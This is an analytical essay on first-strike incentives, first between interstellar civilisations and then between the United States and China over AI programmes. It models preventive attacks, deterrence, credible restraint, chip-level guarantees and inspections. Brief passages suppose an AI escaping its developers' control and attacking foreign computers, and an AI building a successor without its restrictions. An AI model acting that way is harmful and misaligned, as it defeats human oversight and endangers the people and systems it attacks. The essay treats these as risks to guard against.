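**Invasion fleets** are the least promising way to attack because they have to stop. Millidge's essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), gives two reasons. Ships can't count on finding equipment at the destination to slow them down, so they must carry braking fuel, and the attacker has to accelerate that fuel too. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel per tonne of ship, the attacker has to launch ten tonnes for every tonne it lands. Braking also means pointing the exhaust at the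 enemy, perhaps for thousands of years.

A prepared defender would break up its large structures and scatter billions of habitats on changing orbits. Millidge compares attacking such a civilisation to "trying to punch holes in a fog". Wiblin concludes that an attacker would lose more in a war than it could gain, unless it valued destruction for its own sake.

The defender's advantage is smaller between neighbouring stars than between galaxies. Suppose a habitat can change its speed by one kilometre per second. In the time it takes light from the habitat to reach an attacker in the other galaxy and a beam to come back, the habitat could move almost 17 light-years from where the attacker expects it. If the attacker is only ten light-years away, the round trip takes 20 years, and the habitat could move about 630 million kilometres, or four times the Earth's distance from the sun. It would still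 be hard to hit, but an attacker with many weapons could search that volume far more easily.

A planet can't dodge a projectile, and Wiblin accepts that a civilisation confined to one, like ours, is an exception to everything he says about defence. He thinks humanity could almost certainly have backups on random orbits around the sun within 1,000 years. But if a hostile civilisation within about 470 light-years saw the light that leaves Earth today and fired at once, its projectiles would arrive before then. The opportunity for a first strike therefore exists while a civilisation is young and concentrated, and closes as it spreads out.

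In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers the possibility that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, so that whoever settled one first could keep it indefinitely. He and his colleague Fin Moorhouse have argued for working out early how to divide up resources in space, partly because the first claims might last. If first claims did last, post-human civilisations would have little reason to attack one another once they had settled, but a strong reason to race for empty systems beforehand, and perhaps to stop each other's ships from leaving.

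### Survivors, witnesses and limits to growth

An attacker who wants lasting safety has to destroy every settlement. A civilisation with many settlements would therefore be protected in the same way as a large nuclear force, because some targets would be likely to survive. Even a few survivors could become a threat again. Five thousand people growing in number by 1% a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives half that time, which would require 2% growth.) Copied minds could recover much faster.

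Settling many systems might also take little energy. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. But the same spacecraft would be projectiles if they had no way to slow down, so a civilisation that could settle other systems this easily could also attack them.

Settling many star systems does not protect a civilisation from a weapon that can spread between them. In an online discussion of interstellar travel, Jordan Stone lists possible galaxy-scale catastrophes and notes that nearly all either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. Self-replicating machines are the most familiar example. Physicists have also discussed vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in it. Nobody knows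 whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay. It would also destroy the attacker, so it would appeal only to someone who did not put survival first.

An attack could also **reveal the attacker**, because the launch may be visible and the projectile's path points back to its origin. Accelerating one tonne to 90% of the speed of light takes at least a fifth of the energy humanity uses in a year, which would not necessarily make the launch visible. The attacker could also hide its home system by firing from an uninhabited one, but setting up a base there would take years and give the target more time to grow.

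Third parties might punish an attacker for fear of being attacked next. Korhonen combines this risk with that of retaliation. To escape unharmed, an attacker must identify all the right targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and face no witness able and willing to punish it. If the attacker is 95% sure of each condition, its chance of being attacked in return is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance rises to 34%. Korhonen compares these odds with the much smaller losses that strategists think would have deterred the United States or Russia, and concludes that a rational civilisation would rarely attack.

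That comparison leaves out the danger of waiting. If a civilisation thinks its neighbour is 50% likely to destroy it one day, a strike that carries an 18.5% risk of being destroyed looks safer than waiting. On Korhonen's figures, a civilisation is deterred only if it thinks the danger from its neighbour is below 18.5%.

People who think the danger of attack is large have usually added up small risks over a very long time. A constant 1% risk per century adds up to 63% over 10,000 years, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the total never reaches 2%. The risk might well fall over time if a neighbouring civilisation becomes harder to hurt as it spreads out, and so has less to fear.

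A civilisation that witnessed an attack might not punish the attacker, because doing so would reveal itself and it might prefer to leave the job to another civilisation. However, Karim Jebari and Andrea Asker argued in 2024 that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many, and that something, which they did not identify, keeps them from attacking each other. If so, a newcomer would not need to strike first.

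**Growth may level off.** Forethought describes technological maturity as the point where a society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. A civilisation that had reached it could not fall a millionfold behind a newcomer with the same resources, because the newcomer could at best draw level. That would rule out the most extreme sudden leaps, but a neighbour going from helpless to equal would still be a large shift in power. Whether that shift would justify an attack depends on whether an equal could do much harm across light-years, and so on the balance between attack and defence.

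### Agreements made before departure

Liu's civilisations meet as strangers, but descendants of Earth could agree on terms before anyone left. Forethought suggests that two countries could make a treaty and build its enforcement into all their military and police AIs. Each country would need to understand the other's AIs well enough to check that they were loyal to the treaty, which nobody can yet do. Every ship could then carry the same enforcing AI, and the settlers could periodically reload the original copy to make sure that later versions had not drifted. The parties could go further and send only a joint successor, like the merged AIs that Dai imagined.

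An enforcing AI in each star system would directly answer Torres's argument that settlers can't trust one another because no police could reach them in time, since the AI would already be there. But it would have to withstand a society of very capable minds who might want to remove it, and if it failed, the neighbours would learn of this only years later. A settlement that feared such a failure would again have to guess its neighbours' intentions from information that was years old.

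The parties also have to want the treaty. Stone imagines one superpower that can expand to other stars and another that cannot. The weaker one could threaten nuclear war unless it got its share, but Stone doubts anyone would believe it would destroy itself over distant star systems. The stronger one might then start expanding without signing the treaty. That would be less likely if several powers could launch ships at about the same time, since each would gain from limits on the others.

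### Which premises could be tested

Engineers and economists on Earth could test the premise of a sudden leap by measuring how quickly automated industry doubles its output and what slows it down. A doubling time of decades would mean that neighbours a few light-years apart could wait and watch without much risk. Research on reading the goals of AI systems would show whether intentions are impossible to verify, at least for civilisations that use related designs and can exchange inspectors before they separate.

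Experiments could also help answer some questions about the weapons. If a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light hit a milligram of dust, the impact would have the energy of about 28 tonnes of TNT. Measuring interstellar dust and testing materials in particle beams could help show how many projectiles would survive the trip and still be able to steer.

Earth's survival is weaker evidence against a hostile civilisation nearby than it seems. Wiblin reasons that a hostile galaxy-spanning civilisation nearby could have destroyed the planet long ago, so there probably isn't one. But observers exist only on planets that haven't been destroyed, so they would find that their own planet had survived even if most inhabited planets were hit. If attackers react to technology instead of life, there has hardly been time for an attack. Strong radio signals have been leaving Earth for about 90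 years. A civilisation that noticed the earliest ones and fired at once could have hit Earth by now only if it was within about 43 light-years, a region with roughly a thousand stars.

Astronomers can also search for the waste heat of large civilisations. Finding several close together and undisturbed would be strong evidence against the dark forest hypothesis, but finding none would be weak evidence either way, since other civilisations might be hiding, might have died out or might never have existed. Nobody can test whether civilisations in general put survival first until somebody finds another one, or until human settlements have lived apart long enough to become strangers to one another.

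## What would weaken the reason to strike first?

Unlike civilisations in different star systems, governments on Earth can negotiate, inspect each other's sites and change their plans within months, so they have more ways to make a first strike unattractive. By the inequality used earlier for AI programmes, attacking is better than waiting when e × q × L > C, where q is the chance that waiting leads to a loss, L is the size of that loss, e is the chance that an attack prevents it, and C is what the attacker would lose by attacking. A remedy has to lower e, q or L, raise C, or correct a government's mistaken estimate of one of them.

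| What the remedy changes | Examples | Mueller's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Size or speed of the power shift (q and L) | Limits on AI chips, slower development | None |
| Chance that a strike works (e) | Dispersal, hardening, spare data centres | Protection |
| Cost of a strike (C) | Threats to retaliate, better ways to identify an attacker | Threatened retaliation |
| What the weaker side expects afterwards (q and L) | Binding promises, shared benefits | Reassurance |
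| What each side knows | Inspections, published test results, incident channels | Mostly reassurance |

The last column uses the three approaches from Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Those approaches don't cover limits on AI growth, because Mueller starts with a rival that already has a motive to attack and asks how to dissuade it.

### Protection, and the danger while it is unfinished

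An AI programme's data centres need defences against missiles, its software against hackers, and its researchers against bribery or assassination. Spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries, would help the programme recover from successful attacks. Mueller points out that the owner bears most of the burden of these measures in advance, partly through slower progress, and that an attacker can still choose the point left exposed. A low chance of success also does little to deter an attack that costs almost nothing. If q is 0.3 and L is 100, a hacking attempt with a 1% chance of success saves 0.3 on average, so it is worth making if it costs less than that.

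Protection can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a programme will cause it 100 units of harm, and will know for certain within a year. Attacking would cause the rival 15 units of harm and has a 60% chance of working, but that chance will fall to 10% once the owner hardens the site.

| Rival's choice | Average loss if the site stays exposed | Average loss if hardening finishes within the year |
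|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 27 | 27 |
| Wait, then attack only if the programme proves dangerous | 16.5 | 31.5 |
| Never attack | 30 | 30 |

If the site stays exposed, the rival does best to wait for evidence, and in seven cases out of ten it will find no reason to attack. If hardening is under way, waiting means losing the chance to act on the evidence, so the rival attacks at once. Once the site is hardened, an attack would raise the rival's average loss to 42, so it would leave the site alone.

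An owner can reduce this danger by starting construction early. If the rival sees only a 10% chance of a serious loss, its expected loss is 19 if it attacks now and 10 if it never attacks. But the construction may raise the rival's estimate, because a government that sees a company burying its computers may conclude that they are not for ordinary business. In this example, attacking immediately becomes the better choice once the estimate passes 25%.

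Mueller concedes that a country cannot both protect its AI programme fully and leave it vulnerable to reassure its rival. He adds that most protective measures, unlike tanks or bombers, give the country little offensive power, though they would still let it finish the AI that its rival fears.

### Threats that fit small attacks

Survivable nuclear forces already make a large attack on either country's AI industry very dangerous. They do less to prevent sabotage that kills nobody, because few governments would believe a threat to answer it with nuclear weapons. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter it either. A country that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI programme in exchange for damaging the leader's, so Mueller thinks the threatened punishment would have to go beyond AI.

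A government could announce exactly which acts it would punish, but its rival could then safely do anything just short of them. The government could also build its data centres near cities, so that an attack on them would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues, in their plan for deterrence by sabotage, recommend building them away from cities to spare civilians.

A secret attacker also discounts any threat of retaliation by its chance of going unidentified. If retaliation would do it 40 units of harm and it thinks the victim has a 25% chance of identifying it, the expected harm is only 10. If better detective work raised that estimate to 75%, the expected harm would rise to 30 without any new weapon or harsher threat. Mueller regards the ability to identify attackers as desirable without reservation, since it supports retaliation and threatens only those who have attacked.

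### Which promises of restraint would a rival believe?

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, examines how the United States could show that it would not threaten other nations' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call such a threat "trampling". They aim to protect the United States from a preventive attack, so their proposal does not depend on goodwill towards China.

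Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. A penalty that would restrain the United States today may have little effect on it after AI has multiplied its wealth and power. And even if its present leaders are sincere, they may change their minds or leave office before the country gains the lead.

States often try to prove their intentions by accepting costs. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost, which differ in when the government incurs them and whether it can avoid them.

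| Kind of cost | Example | When the government pays | Could it restrain an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Reputation staked on a public promise | Only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk | Money spent now to show sincerity | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment | Years of upkeep for a military base | Later, whatever it does | No |
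| Reducible | Assets handed to a third party | Now, but it recovers them by keeping the promise | Yes, if the assets are worth enough |

An example with invented numbers shows why a sunk cost fails to signal restraint. Suppose domination is worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 30 in a preventive war. If an expensive gesture would prevent the war, the restrained government would accept a loss of up to 30 to make it. The aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 80, because it would avoid the war and later gain 50 from domination. The government that the rival should fear is therefore more willing to make the gesture.

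A large enough penalty for breaking the promise would deter even an aggressive government. If the penalty is 20, that government still gains 30 by breaking its word, but if the penalty is 60, domination leaves it 10 worse off. Both kinds of government would make this promise to avoid a war, so the rival still can't tell which kind it faces, but it can expect either kind to keep the promise.

#### Measures available now

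The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into **model specifications**, the documents that set out how developers intend an AI to behave. It could also promote officials with a record of restraint and keep up regular talks that would give China fresh evidence if American aims changed. Patell and Guest think each measure would be weak alone, but several together might reassure China.

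Congress could make a surprise attack harder to order. A president who uses limited force without prior approval must now report to Congress within 48 hours and has 60 days to end the hostilities. An AI-enabled first strike might be over before the first deadline. A 2014 bill to strengthen consultation defined a significant conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A strike by software or unmanned weapons might meet neither condition, so Congress would need a new definition. It would also have to tighten the rules on covert action, which allow a president to keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely in extraordinary circumstances.

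China might also judge American intentions by what American companies do. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of state power, according to a study that *Demonstrating Restraint* cites.

#### After the lead becomes overwhelming

Most of these restraints weaken just when the rival needs them. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains by it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but this matters less to a state that no longer needs those governments. Patell and Guest think some concern for reputation would survive, since a country that could outgrow its rivals might not want to rule them as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough.

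They therefore consider more drastic measures, all of which they call speculative. In **escrow**, a third party would hold American assets and return them only if the United States kept its word. Money is a poor choice, because a deposit worth 5% of the economy would be worth only 0.5% after the economy grew tenfold. AI chips might work better. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. To attack without losing the chips, the United States would have to seize them and defeat its adversary at the same time.

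**Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal and nobody could trigger them with a faked attack. A weapon that switches itself off outside a set area would be easier to trust, because it only has to detect its own location. **Automatic degradation** would punish an attacker by disabling some of its own assets, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a similar rule, under which a formal complaint would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a rival could forge the evidence that triggers the cut and then attack while the data centres had no power.

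The most complete guarantee to a rival would be an AI that refused to help dominate another country. Present methods cannot make an AI refuse reliably, and the rival would also have to rule out a second, hidden AI. Even an AI that did refuse might help build a successor that lacked the restriction, or invent a weapon that people could use without the AI's help.

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very hard to prove its restraint to a rival that is certain of both an overwhelming American lead and an American wish to exploit it. Real governments are less certain, so partial reassurance may be enough. Suppose China sees an 80% chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get one if it is, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The combined chance is about 34%, above the 25%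 at which attacking becomes the better choice in the earlier example. If American measures reduced only the 60% estimate, to 40%, the combined chance would be about 22%, and China would do better to wait. If China were certain that the United States would get a decisive lead, that estimate would have to fall below 25%.

### Limits built into chips

None of these promises would stop the power shift itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a technology that could limit it. Each AI chip would have a second processor that lets others verify what the chip has done and will do. Governments could use such chips to check that training runs follow agreed rules, or to preserve a balance of power when one country would otherwise pull far ahead.

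Neither side would want to rely on a processor its rival had designed. The two sides could design one together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each could contribute its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Either way, the sides would still need a tamper-proof case that both trusted, or one case inside another.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a country had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 5,000 the chance exceeds 99%, but with 100 it is below 10%. The method therefore works well against secret training runs, which need many chips, but poorly against the theft of a finished model, which may take only one compromised device. Governments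 would also have to find or register the powerful chips that companies had already bought without the extra processor.

Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop. If AI progress accelerated before it was ready, the two sides would have to trust each other without it.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that governments would accept inspections of AI. Inspectors could visit a nuclear plant without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces. AI has both civilian and military uses, often in the same system, so a thorough inspection could expose commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware.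 This would help a government count its rival's AI weapons, but it would help less with a civilian AI that speeds up research, which might shift the balance of power before anyone had used it to build a weapon.

### Sharing the benefits

Sharing the gains from AI would give a weaker state something to lose by attacking, much as trade and legal rights might give an AI something to lose by attacking humans. In the earlier example, attacking an exposed site saves the attacker 18 on average and loses it 15. If the attacker would also forfeit shared benefits worth 10, its loss would rise to 25, more than the attack saves. Mueller advises making such benefits continuous and conditional on good behaviour, because a state that has received everything in advance has no further benefits to lose by attacking.

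The kind of technology the leader shares matters as much as the amount. If the shared technology raised the chance that a rival's cyberattack would succeed from 60% to 90%, an attack would save 27 and would again be worthwhile despite the lost benefits. Sharing a new medicine carries less of this risk than sharing access to a leading AI model. Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats emphasize uses such as eradicating disease, which would benefit China too. Mueller mentions joint projects between American and Chinese companies, and thinks even a group of allied countries without China might reassure Beijing if the allies seemed likely to moderate American behaviour.

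China may already expect to gain from American progress. Mueller says its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories but have little reason to wreck them.

### Slower growth, or faster growth in the open

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter of the collection that prolonged uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. While governments don't know how far their rivals have got, they may misjudge one another and assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker transition would shorten the uncertainty if governments could see test results and the scale of each other's computing. AGI might then help them predict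 how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

Miles Brundage, in the next chapter, thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. According to Brundage, by 2025 AI companies were giving outside testers only days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He fears that a strategic balance that took decades to settle during the Cold War could change within weeks. Automated systems might also start a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can use a hotline.

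Whether a faster transition is safer depends on how much it raises the annual risk of war. If each year of uncertainty carries a 1% risk, the total is about 18% over 20 years and about 5% over five. But if racing through the transition in five years raised the annual risk to 5%, the total would be about 23%. In this example, the five-year transition is safer only if the annual risk stays below about 4%. Nobody has measured the annual risk at either pace. Brundage has some direct evidence that competition shortens testing, while Kreps relies mainly on the Cold War analogy and on forecasting abilities that AGI may not have.

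Kreps and Brundage also expected different timetables. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, little of that period is left to shorten, and there is very little time to make AI safe. Both want more openness, but a slow transition could be open too, so Kreps's argument for openness is stronger than her argument for speed.

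A cap on how fast AI capability grows would directly slow the shift in power. In the bargaining models, a rising side can compensate its rival for a gradual shift but not for a sudden one, so a cap could prevent war even if the total shift stayed the same. But a country that secretly broke the cap could gain a lead over everyone who obeyed it, so a cap without good verification may leave each side more suspicious than before.

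RAND's Rideout strategy relies on resilience however fast AI progresses. Frelinger and Mueller also propose developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons and keeping future leaders' options open, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy needs no agreement with China, which is a large practical advantage. But it does little to reduce China's fear of the United States, and some means of countering AI weapons could look to China like preparation for an attack.

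In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr also proposes that both countries formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small, uneven steps, so that neither side ever faces a single moment when it must act or lose. If he is right, resilience and better intelligence might be enough. If progress is sudden, the pledges would be hardest to keep when they were most needed.

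### When openness makes matters worse

Opening an AI programme to inspection can prevent an attack if the rival would otherwise strike, but it can provoke one if the rival would otherwise hold back. Suppose the rival will attack if it sees more than a 25% chance that the programme will soon be decisive. If its estimate is 40%, it will attack without an inspection. An inspection that reveals the truth lowers the chance of attack to 40%, because the rival then attacks only if the danger is real. If its estimate is 20%, it would leave the programme alone without an inspection. Inspecting creates a 20% chance of attack, because the rival might learn that it will soon be too late to act.

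Openness about capability is therefore safest when combined with protection or a believable promise about how the leader will use its strength. Even announcing a restriction can reveal too much. Patell and Guest warn that a rival might infer from new rules for secret AI weapons that such weapons are coming. Companies can alarm rivals even with false claims, since they attract investors by promising enormous power. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but he admits that the US government is heard much less than the companies.

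A leader would also prefer to open its programme only when inspections would reassure its rival, so the rival would soon learn to treat a refusal as a warning. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing to regular inspections before either knows what inspectors will find.

### What governments and companies have promised

The United States and China had begun talking about AI risks by late 2026. In September, their trade negotiators held "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on the subject, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China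 agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The incident channel would let each government alert the other directly. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

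These steps could prevent some mistakes. If an AI escaped its developers' control and attacked computers abroad, a quick warning might persuade the victim that no government had ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, so agreeing on a channel before a comparable AI crisis is an improvement. But the channel works only if one government chooses to report an embarrassing failure and the other believes it. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to call it an accident. Exchanging test methods doesn't limit how fast either country's AI can grow, so it doesn't stop the shift in power.

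Companies' promises have had a similar weakness. Brundage noted in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. With that exception, competition can undo the promises meant to restrain it. Brundage wants common standards, independent checks and incentives to comply, and notes that governments have a practical place to start because few firms can make advanced chips.

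Governments already enforce some controls on those chips, but for a different purpose. The United States restricts exports to keep its lead, and Vaynman and Volpe doubt that these restrictions can prevent rough parity with China. If they succeeded, China would fall further behind and have more reason to fear what the United States might do with its lead.
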